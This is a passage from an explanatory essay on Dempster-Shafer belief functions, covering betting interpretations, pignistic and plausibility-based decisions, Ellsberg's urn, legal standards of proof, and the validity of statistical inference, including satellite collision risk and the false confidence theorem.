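The rule does help when we have no idea how the organisers will choose the winner. All the mass is then on the whole frame, so the Bel that ticket 1 will lose is 0 and we believe nothing about any particular ticket. A person who spreads probability equally over the tickets would still be 0.999 sure that ticket 1 will lose, and surer still if someone divided the possibilities more finely. With Bel, people cannot acquire firm beliefs just by counting possibilities. But this is awkward for anyone who takes Bel as the right degree of confidence. Even with a million tickets, if the method of choosing is unknown,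 the Bel that ticket 1 will lose is 0, the same as the Bel that it will win. Few people would find it reasonable to be equally confident of both.

We could try to repair the rule for fair lotteries by also requiring that nothing supports the opposite. In the fair draw, "ticket 1 will win" has a Bel of 0.001, so we would no longer believe that ticket 1 will lose. But suppose the organisers sort the tickets into 500 pairs, draw one pair fairly, and then pick the winner from that pair by a method they keep secret. Each pair has a mass of 0.002.

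| How the organisers choose the winner | Bel(ticket 1 loses) | Bel(ticket 1 wins) |
|---|---|---|
| A fair draw | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| We have no idea | 0 | 0 |
| A fair draw of a pair, then a secret choice | 0.998 | 0 |

In the last row, the claim that ticket 1 will lose has strong support and its opposite has none. The same is true of every other ticket, so the lottery paradox returns.

A threshold on Bel works well when all the evidence points the same way. If everything we know comes from one witness whose reliability is above the threshold, we believe what she said and whatever follows from it, and nothing else. More generally, if the focal sets are nested, each inside the next, then the focal sets inside both A and B are those inside whichever of the two contains fewer, so Bel(A and B) is the smaller of Bel(A) and Bel(B). If both claims pass the threshold, so does their conjunction, and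 our beliefs can't contradict one another however many we have.

This stops being true when separate items of evidence support separate claims. If 100 independent witnesses, each with a reliability of 0.995, report on 100 unrelated matters, every report passes the threshold of 0.99, but the claim that all the reports are true has a Bel of only about 0.61. We would then believe each report without believing that all of them are true. These beliefs don't contradict each other, and a threshold on probability would lead to the same result.

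The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions an alternative to the threshold, which is to believe a claim if your degree of belief in it is higher than your degree of belief that it is false. For probabilities this is the same as a threshold of one half, but for Bel it is much looser. The detective who heard a woman's voice on a microphone that was probably in the wrong place has a Bel of 0.1 that a woman did it and 0 that a man did. By this rule she should believe that a woman did it, even though there is a 90 per cent chance that her evidence is worthless.

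## Which number should guide bets, decisions and verdicts?

Bayesians use bets to argue that a person's degrees of belief must be probabilities. Suppose a ticket on a hypothesis pays 1 if the hypothesis is true and nothing if it is false. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti took a person's probability for the hypothesis to be the price at which she would either buy or sell the ticket. If her prices break the rules of probability, an opponent can offer her a set of trades, each acceptable at those prices, that together lose her money whatever happens. Bayesians call such a set a Dutch book.

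Bel cannot be a price of this kind. With no evidence, A and not-A both have a Bel of 0, so she would sell a ticket on each for 0. One of them must pay out, so she is certain to lose 1. After the short-sighted witness reports a man, she would sell a ticket on "a man did it" for 0.8 and one on "Mary did it" for 0, and lose 0.2. The sure loss always equals the gap between Bel and Pl. Pl also fails as a single price, because she would buy the same two tickets for 1 and 0.2 and get back only 1.

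### Two prices instead of one

She avoids the loss if Bel is only her highest buying price for a ticket and Pl is her lowest selling price.

| Ticket | Buys for at most | Sells for at least |
|---|---|---|
| A man did it | 0.8 | 1 |
| Mary did it | 0 | 0.2 |

An opponent who sells her both tickets receives at most 0.8 and pays out 1. An opponent who buys both from her pays at least 1.2 and gets back 1. With no evidence, she would buy at 0 and sell at 1, so in practice she does not bet.

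Each price determines the other. Someone who sells a ticket on A for 0.9 gains 0.9 if A is false and loses 0.1 if it is true. Buying a ticket on not-A for 0.1 has the same results. So a person who will pay up to Bel(not-A) for a ticket on not-A will sell a ticket on A for at least 1 − Bel(not-A), which is Pl(A).

Kerkvliet and Meester (2017), in *A behavioral interpretation of belief functions*, build a theory on these two prices, partly to answer critics who reject any account of uncertainty without a betting interpretation. They call a person coherent if she accepts every bet that can only win, ignores the size of the stakes, and accepts two bets together whenever she accepts each separately. They admit this is an idealisation, since someone might risk 1 euro on A but not a million. A coherent person never faces a sure loss. Her prices have to be probabilities only if she also buys and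 sells at the same price, an assumption that proponents of the Dutch book argument usually leave unstated.

A bettor's buying prices can be coherent without forming a belief function. Halpern gives an example with two four-sided dice, one fair and one that lands only on 1 or 3, with equal probability. A bettor who doesn't know which die is in use, and values each ticket by whichever die is worse for it, will pay a total of 1 for "1 or 2" and "2 or 3" but only 3/4 for "1, 2 or 3" and "2". If her prices formed a belief function, the second total would be at least as large as the first.

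Kerkvliet and Meester therefore add a condition. If all we know is that the outcome lies in some set E, a bet guarantees us its lowest payoff in E. If the guarantees of one collection of bets add up to at least as much as those of another for every E, a person must be willing to pay at least as much in total for the first collection. The prices in the dice example break this condition, because the guarantees of the tickets on "1, 2 or 3" and "2" always add up to at least as much as those of the other two. They prove that the buying prices of coherent people who satisfy the condition are exactly the belief functions. *Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions* (2015) has an earlier version of the result.

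The theorem describes which buyers' prices form a belief function, but a buyer does not need to meet the extra condition to protect herself from exploitation. No opponent can exploit the person with the unknown die. Kerkvliet and Meester find the condition very reasonable but accept that it is open to debate. It will seem natural mainly to someone who already thinks of information as a mass function, that is, as weights on sets of possibilities.

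### Shafer's objections and his own interpretation

Shafer sees the Dutch book argument as "a series of non sequiturs". He asks why a person should name one price at which she would both buy and sell a bet. He sees nothing incoherent in asking for a spread between the two prices, or in refusing to gamble at all. She might also gamble only against people who know no more than she does, or only at rates she knows to be fair. The early probabilists used a single price because in a game of chance it was the fair one, at which a player would break even in the long run. De Finetti replaced the fair price with a personal one, and Shafer finds no justification for requiring a person to have only one such price.

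He does not think two prices are enough either. They leave out what evidence the person has and why it supports those prices, so we cannot compare that evidence with our own. They also give no rule for combining items of evidence.

*A Betting Interpretation for Probabilities and Dempster-Shafer Degrees of Belief* (Shafer, 2010) offers an alternative based on the work of the mathematician Jean Ville. In Ville's view, asserting a set of probabilities means predicting that no strategy of betting at the odds they imply will multiply the money it risks by a large factor. If the probabilities are right, a strategy has at most a 1 in 100 chance of turning 1 euro into 100 euros. The prediction is about a long run of similar bets, and nobody has to be willing to offer them.

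If an opponent sells tickets for 0.9 each on what a long series of witnesses like Betty say, and these witnesses are reliable 90 per cent of the time, at least nine tickets in ten will pay out. Reliable witnesses tell the truth, and some unreliable ones are right by luck. The opponent therefore has no prospect of getting rich. This interpretation of Bel is one-sided, because someone who buys the tickets at 0.9 may do very well. Shafer's paper instead states the guarantee for a strategy that buys at Bel(A), but that must be a slip, because with no evidence Bel is 0 and a buyer would get tickets for nothing.

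The prediction also depends on judging that knowing what the witnesses said would not help the opponent, which Shafer calls a judgement of irrelevance. If half of all reports of fallen trees are false, as in the earlier table of 1,100 occasions, an opponent who knew this could sell tickets only when a fallen tree was reported, collect 0.9 for each and pay out on half of them. Dempster's rule also requires the judgement that learning what both items of evidence mean helps the opponent only by ruling out conflicting combinations.

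Shafer argues that de Finetti's approach cannot justify such changes of belief. It can justify the price a person should pay today for a ticket on B that will be refunded if A turns out false, but not her paying the same price tomorrow, after learning A. Ville's approach covers both days because it concerns what a strategy can achieve over time. However, it gives no rule for responding to a single offer at a price between Bel and Pl.

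### Smets's pignistic probability

People often have to choose even when they lack information. Strat (2013), in *Making Decisions with Belief Functions*, points out that no theory can recommend an action in such cases without an additional assumption. Smets made the best-known proposal for making decisions with belief functions. He accepts the Dutch book argument for decisions but not for beliefs, so he distinguishes a "credal" level, where a person holds beliefs, from a "pignistic" level, where she acts on them (the Latin *pignus* means a bet). At the pignistic level she needs a probability function, which she calculates from her belief function when she has to decide.

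Smets derives the calculation from a story. Two friends will toss a fair coin, and the winner will visit you tonight. You can buy only one drink (coke, wine or beer), and you have a belief function for what each friend would choose. You could work out betting probabilities for each friend's choice and average them, or you could average the two belief functions and then work out betting probabilities for the visitor's choice. Smets thinks both methods should give the same probabilities, a requirement he calls linearity. He adds that relabelling the possible answers should make no difference (anonymity) and that an impossible answer should have a probability of 0.

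These axioms leave only one possible formula:

1. Suppose all the mass is on one set B. Answers outside B are impossible and get 0.
2. If we swap two members of B, the belief function stays the same, so by anonymity they have equal probabilities. Each member of B therefore gets 1/|B|, where |B| is the number of answers in B.
3. Every belief function is an average of cases like this, in which the case for B has weight m(B). By linearity, its betting probabilities are the same average of theirs.

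So the pignistic probability of an answer x is

BetP(x) = the sum of m(B) / |B| over all B that contain x.

After the witness and the blond hair, the masses in the murder case are 0.48 on {John}, 0.32 on {Peter, John}, 0.12 on {John, Mary} and 0.08 on all three suspects. If we split each mass equally among the suspects in its set, John gets all of the 0.48, half of the 0.32, half of the 0.12 and a third of the 0.08, for a total of 0.727. Peter gets 0.187 and Mary 0.087.

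The argument depends mostly on linearity. Smets (2005) argues that linearity is not ad hoc, because anyone who accepts expected utility theory must accept it. Under that theory, people should choose the option with the highest probability-weighted average value, so this defence will not persuade someone who doubts that the theory applies when probabilities are unknown.

### Cobb and Shenoy's alternative

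Cobb and Shenoy (2003), in *On Transforming Belief Function Models to Probability Models*, defend a different conversion, which rescales the plausibilities of the single answers so that they add up to 1. The suspects' plausibilities are 1, 0.4 and 0.2, which add up to 1.6, so John's probability is 1/1.6 = 0.625.

| Suspect | Bel | Pl | Pignistic probability | Rescaled plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
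| John | 0.48 | 1 | 0.727 | 0.625 |
| Peter | 0 | 0.40 | 0.187 | 0.25 |
| Mary | 0 | 0.20 | 0.087 | 0.125 |

Their main argument is that this conversion agrees with Dempster's rule. If we rescale the plausibilities from the witness and from the hair separately, multiply the results for each suspect and rescale again, we get the last column. The same steps with pignistic probabilities give 0.689, 0.212 and 0.098, which differ from those in the table.

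The difference can reverse a conclusion. In an example that Cobb and Shenoy take from Delmotte and Smets, 30 sensors try to identify an aircraft as friend or foe. Eleven of them work 99 per cent of the time, and ten of these indicate a friend. The other 19 work 90 per cent of the time, and 18 of these indicate a foe. Dempster's rule makes "friend" about ten times as plausible as "foe", and the rescaled plausibilities give the same ratio. But if we convert each reading to a pignistic probability before multiplying, "foe" becomes about 11 times as probable as "friend".

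Smets answers that we should combine evidence at the credal level and convert to pignistic probabilities only when we have to decide, which here also gives about ten to one for a friend. Cobb and Shenoy find this unsatisfactory because people make decisions throughout an inquiry, and those decisions affect what they learn next. But a person can keep the masses and convert them afresh for each decision. The example does show that pignistic probabilities are a poor way to store evidence.

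The right odds for the aircraft depend on how broken sensors behave. If a broken sensor would have given the same reading whatever the aircraft was, a reading from a 99 per cent sensor favours its answer by 1 to 0.01, or 100 to 1, which is the ratio of the plausibilities. If broken sensors report "friend" or "foe" at random, the odds are 0.995 to 0.005, or 199 to 1, which is the pignistic ratio. A Bayesian who knew that broken sensors report at random would therefore conclude that the aircraft was a foe.

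Rescaled plausibilities are worse betting prices than pignistic probabilities. Suppose a crime boss tosses a fair coin, sends Mary if it lands heads, and otherwise sends Peter or Paul, chosen in a way we don't know. The masses are 0.5 on {Mary} and 0.5 on {Peter, Paul}. The pignistic probabilities are 0.5 for Mary and 0.25 for each man. All three people have a plausibility of 0.5, so the rescaled plausibilities are 1/3 each, although we know that Mary's chance is 1/2. Someone who repeatedly sold tickets for 1/3 that pay 1 if Mary was sent would lose an average of 1/6 per ticket.

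Cobb and Shenoy reply that the pignistic probabilities are just as vulnerable, because they make Mary twice as likely as Peter, and a person who bets at those odds will lose money if the boss always prefers Peter to Paul. But that loss depends on a preference the boss may not have, whereas the loss at 1/3 follows from a chance we know. Cobb and Shenoy also reject the reading of Bel and Pl as bounds, so they deny that a conversion needs to give every answer a probability between the two. But Mary's chance of being sent is 0.5 on any reading, because a coin toss decides whether she goes.

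Rescaling gives 1/3 because it is equivalent to using Dempster's rule to combine the evidence with an equal prior probability for every answer. Equal priors are sensible if the evidence is testimony and nothing else bears on the question. They are a mistake in the crime boss example, because the coin has already fixed the prior chances.

Smets has a more extreme example with 70 possible answers, where m({h₁}) is 0.30, m({h₂}) is 0.01, and the other 0.69 is on the set of answers from h₂ to h₇₀. The pignistic probability of h₁ is 0.30, 15 times that of h₂. By rescaled plausibility, h₂ is 2.33 times as probable as h₁, and h₁ gets less than 0.01. Cobb and Shenoy defend this result by imagining 500 independent items of evidence exactly like the first, which would make h₂ almost certain under Dempster's rule. Smets would also bet on h₂ if he had all 500 items, but a person who has only the first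 has no reason to bet as if she had the rest.

### How finely to divide the options

Rescaled plausibilities, like pignistic probabilities, depend on how we list the answers. If we again split "John" according to whether he had an accomplice, his Bel and Pl remain 0.48 and 1, but his pignistic probability rises from 0.727 to 0.813 and his rescaled plausibility from 0.625 to 0.769.

Smets gives the example of a guard in a power plant who sees two unfamiliar alarms. According to the manual, one alarm means that circuit C is in state C₁ or C₂, and the other means that circuit D is in state D₁, D₂ or D₃. The guard knows nothing else, so his pignistic (betting) probability is 1/2 for C₁ and 1/3 for D₁. He then reads that C is in state C₁ exactly when D is in state D₁. C₁ and D₁ are now equivalent, and both have a Bel of 0, but Smets keeps their pignistic probabilities at 1/2 and 1/3.

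Smets thinks a Bayesian is worse off. A Bayesian guard who began with 1/2 and 1/3 would have to change at least one, with no basis for deciding which. Smets attributes the difference between his own two numbers to the "betting frame", the list of options on which someone could bet separately.

Without that restriction, an opponent could sell the guard a ticket on C₁ for 1/2 and buy one on D₁ from him for 1/3. The tickets pay out in the same circumstances, so the guard would lose 1/6 for certain. Using a single frame for all the bets prevents this. If the only bets are on C₁ and D₁, then D₂ and D₃ count as one option and both tickets are worth 1/2. If someone also offers a separate bet on D₂, there are three options and both tickets are worth 1/3. The price of a ticket therefore depends on which other tickets are for sale.

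Denœux (2018), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, illustrates the same weakness with an investor who knows nothing about which of three economic scenarios will occur. If she chooses by average payoff, she picks a stock averaging 41 over one averaging 40.3. If she splits the first scenario according to whether there is life on Mars, the averages become 36.25 and 42.5, and she picks the other stock. Learning that Mars is lifeless would make her switch back. Smets's betting frame avoids this reversal because life on Mars affects no payoff, so the two versions of the scenario count as one option. The frame does not help when the finer options have different payoffs and we have no evidence about any of them.

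### Ellsberg's urn

If we reject every way of dividing the masses, we can still calculate an option's lowest and highest expected values. We get the lowest by multiplying the worst payoff in each focal set by that set's mass and adding up the results. This is also the lowest expected value under any probability function in the credal set. We get the highest by using the best payoff in each focal set instead. When an option pays a fixed prize if an event occurs and nothing otherwise, the lowest value is the prize times the event's Bel, and the highest is the prize times its Pl.

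A famous experiment by Daniel Ellsberg shows what difference this makes. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. People choose between winning 100 euros if a ball drawn at random is red and winning it if the ball is black. Then they choose between a prize for "red or yellow" and a prize for "black or yellow". As Smith represents the evidence, the masses are 1/3 on {red} and 2/3 on {black, yellow}, which gives these expected values in euros:

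| Winning colour | Lowest (Bel) | Highest (Pl) | Pignistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Black | 0 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| Red or yellow | 33.3 | 100 | 66.7 |
| Black or yellow | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

Most people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but also prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". No probability function can explain both choices by expected value, since the first requires red to be more probable than black and the second requires the reverse. The choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle. In each pair, both bets pay the same if the ball is yellow, so the payoff on yellow should not affect which one a person prefers.

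A person who goes by the lowest expected value makes both of the popular choices. Other rules give different results:

| Rule | Red or black? | Red or yellow, or black or yellow? |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected value | Red | Black or yellow |
| Highest expected value | Black | Red or yellow |
| Pignistic probability | No preference | No preference |
| Rescaled plausibility | Black | Black or yellow |
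| Smallest expected regret | Black | Black or yellow |

Rescaled plausibility gives red only 0.2 and black 0.4, although exactly a third of the balls are red. The last rule, which Denœux credits to Yager, compares how much each bet could fall short of the other. If the ball isn't red, a person who bet on red may have missed a prize by not choosing black, and that outweighs the smaller chance that a person who bet on black missed one by not choosing red.

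A more flexible rule takes a weighted average, with weight α on the lowest value and 1 − α on the highest. In Ellsberg's experiment, this rule produces the popular choices when α is above one half and the opposite choices when it is below. According to Denœux, Jean-Yves Jaffray introduced the rule for belief functions, and Strat interpreted α as the person's probability that the unknowns will turn out badly. Someone who suspects that the experimenter filled the urn to save money might have a high α.

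Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz set out four requirements for choice under complete ignorance. One is that splitting a scenario in two, as with life on Mars, should not change the decision. They proved that, under some further technical assumptions, a choice that meets all four requirements can depend only on the best and worst outcome of each option.

This causes a serious problem when there are many possibilities. In the earlier lottery with a million tickets and an unknown method of choosing the winner, a bundle of 999,999 tickets has the same best and worst outcomes as a single ticket, so by these rules we should be indifferent between them. Few people would accept that. The average-based rules do better here because the average depends on how many tickets we hold.

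The lowest expected values of separate bets also can't simply be added. The bets on black and yellow are each worth 0, but together they are worth 66.7 euros. A person who owned both and valued each separately might sell them for a euro each. She can avoid this by valuing everything she owns together, but that is harder than pricing one bet at a time.

Ellsberg's experiment therefore supports Bel as part of a description of how people choose when they don't know the odds, but it doesn't show that they choose well. A defender of expected utility can say that the popular choices are a mistake, and a defender of the worst-case rule can say that a known chance of one third is worth more to a cautious person than a chance anywhere between 0 and two thirds. Someone who finds neither side convincing could use another rule that Denœux describes, which prefers one option to another only if its lowest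 value is at least the other's highest. This rule gives no preference in either pair of options in Ellsberg's experiment.

### Standards of proof

A court has to reach a verdict even when the gap between Bel and Pl is large. Suppose the victim's family sues John for damages. The civil standard in many countries is the "balance of probabilities" or "preponderance of the evidence", which lawyers often explain as a probability above one half. John wins if the court uses his Bel of 0.48, but loses if it uses his rescaled plausibility of 0.625, his pignistic probability of 0.727 or his Pl of 1.

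The legal scholar Kevin Clermont has proposed dropping the threshold and comparing the beliefs on the two sides. The claimant wins if Bel(A) is greater than Bel(not-A), and the uncommitted mass counts for neither party. John then loses, because no evidence supports his innocence and Bel(not-A) is therefore 0.

*Other probabilistic accounts for beliefs*, a set of lecture slides that takes its definition of belief functions from Dale Nance's 2019 article *Belief functions and burdens of proof*, asks whether courts could use one of three ratios. The court would find for the claimant if the chosen ratio exceeded some number C:

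| Ratio | Value for John |
|---|---|
| Bel(A) / Bel(not-A) | 0.48 / 0, larger than any C |
| Pl(A) / Pl(not-A) | 1 / 0.52 = 1.92 |
| Bel(A) / Bel(not-A), after adding half the gap to each | 0.74 / 0.26 = 2.85 |

The slides apply the last ratio to a seized crowbar that may belong to a Mr Johnson. Support is 0.5 for his ownership and 0.3 against, with 0.2 uncommitted, so the ratio is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, which exceeds a C of 1.2. The crowbar is blue, and a witness says that Mr Johnson's is unpainted. If this testimony moves the uncommitted 0.2 to the side against ownership, the ratio falls to 1, which is below C, and the finding changes.

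If C is 1, all three ratios give the same verdict as Clermont's comparison. Pl(A) is 1 − Bel(not-A), so the side with the higher Bel also has the higher Pl, and adding the same amount to both beliefs doesn't change which is larger. The choice for the ordinary civil standard is therefore between comparing the two sides and requiring Bel to pass a threshold.

The comparison has the advantage of using evidence for the defendant. When nothing supports John's innocence, it leads to a verdict against him. If John's Bel were still 0.48 but the remaining 0.52 supported his innocence, the verdict would be in his favor, whereas a threshold of one half on Bel would give the same verdict in both cases.

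Its weakness is that very little evidence can be enough. Suppose someone in a town of ten thousand has broken a window, and the only evidence is a witness who names John and is reliable 1 per cent of the time. The belief that John did it is 0.01 and the belief that he did not is 0, so he must pay under the comparison. Splitting the gap equally between "John" and "not John" gives him a probability of 0.505, which is also above one half. Dividing it among the ten thousand residents instead gives him about 0.01. A court that used pignistic probabilities would have to choose between these divisions, and the evidence does not show which is right.

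In criminal cases the standard is proof "beyond reasonable doubt". According to the slides, suggested probabilities include 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99, but no figure is generally accepted. The ratio of the two beliefs is unsuitable because a court using it would convict John on a Bel of 0.48, or even 0.01, as long as nothing supported his innocence. A threshold on Bel fits much better. Requiring a Bel of at least 0.95 for guilt is the same as requiring a Pl of at most 0.05 for innocence, so the court convicts only if almost none of the evidential weight is compatible with innocence. The whole gap between Bel and Pl then counts in the defendant's favour, in keeping with the presumption of innocence.

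Civil courts have less reason to favour the defendant in this way, since wrongly refusing damages may be as bad as wrongly awarding them. They could compare the two beliefs only when the gap between belief and plausibility is small enough, which would protect the man accused of breaking the window. The gap in John's murder case is 0.52, so the result there would depend on where the court set the limit. The belief function doesn't determine that limit, so the court would have to decide how much evidence a claimant should produce.

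## How often will a strongly supported hypothesis be false?

A court that convicts only when Bel is at least 0.95 could still be wrong in more than one in twenty convictions, because nothing in the definition of Bel limits the error rate. In the earlier table of 1,100 occasions, half of the reports of a fallen tree were false, even though witnesses like Betty are reliable 90 per cent of the time. A belief function has a known error rate only if someone builds it to have one. Statisticians have tried to build such functions for data from repeated trials, where they can calculate how often a method will mislead.

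### Two belief functions from ten trials

Suppose a treatment succeeds in 7 of 10 patients, and we want to know its chance of success. The frame is now every number from 0 to 1. An unknown number of this kind is called a parameter, and the likelihood of a possible value is the probability that this value gives to the data. In his 1976 book, Shafer took the plausibility of each value to be its likelihood divided by the highest likelihood of any value. Here the best-fitting chance is 0.7, so

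Pl(chance = θ) = θ⁷(1 − θ)³ / (0.7⁷ × 0.3³).

| Chance of success | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.22 |

The plausibility of a set of values is the highest plausibility of any value in it. "At most 0.5" therefore has a plausibility of 0.44, and "above 0.5" has a belief of 1 − 0.44 = 0.56. "Above 0.5" has a plausibility of 1 because it includes 0.7, so "at most 0.5" has a belief of 0. The focal sets are nested intervals around 0.7.

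Denœux derives this method from three requirements. The belief function should depend on the data only through the likelihoods. Combining it with a prior probability by Dempster's rule should give the same answer as Bayes's theorem. Among the belief functions that meet both conditions, it should be the one that commits us to the least.

Dempster's own construction models each patient as having a hidden number, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the treatment succeeds if this number is no higher than the chance of success. Seven successes in ten patients mean that the chance lies between the seventh and eighth smallest of the ten hidden numbers. On average, those two numbers are 7/11 and 8/11, which are the lower and upper probabilities that Dempster gave in 1966 for the next draw. The Bel of "above 0.5" is the probability that the seventh smallest number exceeds 0.5, which is 848/1,024.

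| Method | Bel(above 0.5) | Bel(at most 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Shafer's likelihood method | 0.56 | 0 |
| Dempster's construction | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| Bayes's theorem, all chances equally likely beforehand | 0.89 | 0.11 |

Shafer's and Dempster's methods give the same belief function for a single patient, but they differ in how they combine patients. Dempster combines the ten belief functions by his rule, whereas Shafer multiplies the ten likelihoods first and then builds one belief function. After one success and one failure, Dempster's method gives "above 0.5" and "at most 0.5" a Bel of 0.25 each, and Shafer's gives both 0. Shafer's likelihood method therefore conflicts with Dempster's rule, and Denœux admits that nobody has convincingly explained why. Denœux also points out a different weakness in Dempster's method. Other assumptions about the hidden numbers would fit the same statistical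 model and could give different beliefs, and it is hard to argue for one assumption over another because nobody observes the hidden numbers.

### The validity condition

The statisticians Ryan Martin and Chuanhai Liu proposed a test for any such method in *Inferential models* (2012). A method is valid if, for every false hypothesis A and every α between 0 and 1,

the probability of getting data that give Bel(A) ≥ 1 − α is at most α.

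With α = 0.05, a false hypothesis may receive a Bel of 0.95 or more in at most 5 per cent of repetitions of the experiment. Since Pl(A) is 1 − Bel(not-A), the condition also means that a true hypothesis rarely gets a low plausibility. In *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016), Martin shows that with a valid method, someone who rejects a hypothesis whenever its Pl is 0.05 or less will reject a true one at most 5 per cent of the time. He also shows that the set of parameter values with a Pl above 0.05 will contain the true value at least 95 per cent of the time, so it is a 95 per cent confidence region.

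Validity limits how often false hypotheses get strong support, but the share of strongly supported hypotheses that are false also depends on how many of the tested hypotheses are false to begin with. Suppose a company tests 1,000 treatments, of which 100 work. A valid method may give a Bel of at least 0.95 to "it works" for 5 per cent of the 900 useless ones, which is 45. If 60 of the 100 good ones also reach 0.95, then 45 of the 105 strongly supported treatments, or 43 per cent, are useless. The court would likewise need to know how many defendants are guilty before it could expect to be wrong only once in twenty convictions, and no property of Bel can provide that information.

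A useless method can also easily meet the condition. One that always returned the vacuous belief function would never support anything false.

### Does the likelihood method pass?

Under the likelihood method, the false hypothesis with the highest Bel is "the parameter is not θ", where θ is the parameter's true value. Its Bel is 1 − Pl(θ), which is 0.95 or more when Pl(θ) is 0.05 or less, so we need to know how often that happens. By a standard theorem, −2 ln Pl(θ) follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples, with one degree of freedom for each parameter. It equals 5.99 when Pl(θ) is 0.05.

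| Number of parameters | How often the false hypothesis gets a Bel of 0.95 or more |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% |
| 2 | 5.0% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 10 | 82% |

The method is cautious for one parameter, exactly right for two and overconfident for three or more. Each extra parameter lets the best-fitting values match chance features of the data more closely, so the true values look worse by comparison. Only the parameters that the hypothesis is about count, so a claim about one parameter in a ten-parameter model still falls in the first row, as long as the sample is large.

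A plausibility of 0.05 therefore means different things in different problems. *Efficiency of Valid Inferential Models* (Raner, 2026) describes a correction called "validification". The new plausibility of a value θ is the probability, if θ were true, of getting data that fit θ no better than the actual data do. Fit is the likelihood of θ divided by the maximum likelihood. For the ten patients and a chance of 0.5, those data are 0 to 3 or 7 to 10 successes, with a total probability of 352/1,024 = 0.34. The plausibility of that chance therefore falls from 0.44 to 0.34, and the Bel of "above 0.5" rises from 0.56 to 0.66. With three parameters and a large sample, the correction instead raises a plausibility of 0.05 to 0.11.

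Readers who know some statistics will recognise the corrected plausibility as a p-value. Raner agrees that the two are alike for single parameter values, but adds that the belief function also assigns a Bel and a Pl to every other hypothesis about the parameter, with the same guarantee for each.

### Satellites that look safer when we know less

Satellite operators have a practical reason to care about validity. When two objects in orbit are about to pass close to each other, the operators estimate the positions from tracking data and calculate the probability of a collision. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, examine a puzzle in these calculations. Take two satellites with a combined radius of 5 metres and a predicted miss distance of 25 metres:

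| Uncertainty in the relative position (standard deviation) | Computed probability of collision |
|---|---|
| 8 m | 0.2% |
| 17.5 m | 1.5% |
| 100 m | 0.12% |
| 800 m | 0.002% |

As uncertainty grows, the computed risk of a collision first rises, because a collision becomes harder to rule out. Beyond a certain point the computed risk falls, because the probability is spread over a larger area and less of it lies in the small region where the satellites would collide. Engineers call this "probability dilution". Taken literally, it implies that an operator could make a satellite safer by using worse tracking data.

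If the uncertainty is ten times the combined radius, the computed probability of a miss is always at least 99.5 per cent, even when the best estimate is a head-on collision. Balch and colleagues report that ratios above ten are normal, since tracking errors are usually hundreds of metres.

Lowering the alarm threshold helps only up to a point. A NASA team treats any computed collision probability above 0.00044 as high risk. When the uncertainty is ten times the combined radius, that threshold catches 91 per cent of impending head-on collisions. At 20 times the radius, it catches 65 per cent. Above about 34 times, it catches none, because no possible data could bring the computed probability up to the threshold. For a combined radius of 5 metres, that limit is an uncertainty of about 170 metres.

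Balch and colleagues recommend drawing a region around each satellite's estimated position, large enough to contain the true position 99.9 per cent of the time. If the two regions don't overlap, even after allowing for the satellites' size, "no collision" has a Bel of about 0.998. If they do overlap, "no collision" has a Bel of 0 and "collision" has a Pl of 1. An operator who manoeuvres whenever the regions overlap will miss at most about 0.23 per cent of impending collisions, provided that the tracking errors are unbiased and normally distributed. Worse data now make the regions larger and the alarms more frequent, as they should. With very poor data, though, nearly every close approach sets off an alarm. Balch and colleagues expect operators to respond to most early alarms by collecting more data rather than by manoeuvring.

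### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues trace the problem to additivity. If belief must add up to 1, an operator with poor data who has little belief in a collision must have a lot of belief in a miss. Their theorem shows that the same problem can arise with any method that turns data into an ordinary probability distribution over a continuous parameter, as long as the density has a finite peak. For any level of belief below 1, such as 0.99, and any frequency below 100 per cent, such as 99 per cent, some false hypothesis will receive at least that much belief at least that often.

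The proof uses a small interval around the parameter's true value. The interval's probability is at most its width times the peak of the density, so a narrow enough interval has probability below 0.01 for nearly all data sets. For those data sets, the hypothesis that the parameter lies *outside* the interval has probability above 0.99, even though it is false.

For example, a balance has random errors with a standard deviation of 1 gram, and an object weighs exactly 50 grams. Without prior information, the usual distribution for the weight is a bell curve centred on the reading, with a peak of about 0.4 per gram. The interval from 49.95 to 50.05 grams therefore gets a probability of at most 0.04. So the false hypothesis that the weight is more than 0.05 grams away from 50 gets a probability of at least 0.96, whatever the reading.

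Few people would want to test that hypothesis, and Martin accepts that many of these hypotheses are trivial. But he also gives a less contrived example, about the ratio of a population's standard deviation to its mean. He simulated 1,000 samples of ten observations each from a population in which this ratio was 10, and used a prior that Bayesian statisticians had designed for estimating it. The false hypothesis that the ratio was at most 9 usually got a posterior probability close to 1. In his experience, the problem mostly arises with hypotheses about quantities that depend non-linearly on the parameters, as the distance between two satellites depends on their coordinates. He is most concerned that users of a method generally don't know which hypotheses it handles badly.

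### Why validity needs a gap

A method that must be valid for *every* hypothesis therefore cannot have additive beliefs. If it did, "The weight is not exactly 50 grams" would have a probability of 1 whatever the reading, even when the weight is exactly 50 grams. Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026) explain in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* that if someone joins together many hypotheses that the evidence merely fails to rule out, additivity alone will give the combined hypothesis a high probability. "Not 50" gets its probability this way from countless other weights, even though perhaps none of them fits the reading better than 50 does.

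A gap between Bel and Pl is not enough to prevent this. Suppose we toss a fair coin 100 times. Under Dempster's construction, the hypothesis that the chance of heads is not exactly one half gets a Bel of 1 minus the probability that a fair coin gives the number of heads we saw. The most likely number, 50, has a probability of only 0.08, so this false hypothesis gets a Bel of at least 0.92 in every possible run. With 1,000 tosses, it always gets at least 0.97. Dempster's belief function is valid for "above one half" and "at most one half", but not for this hypothesis. Shafer's likelihood method gives it a Bel of 0 when exactly half the tosses land heads.

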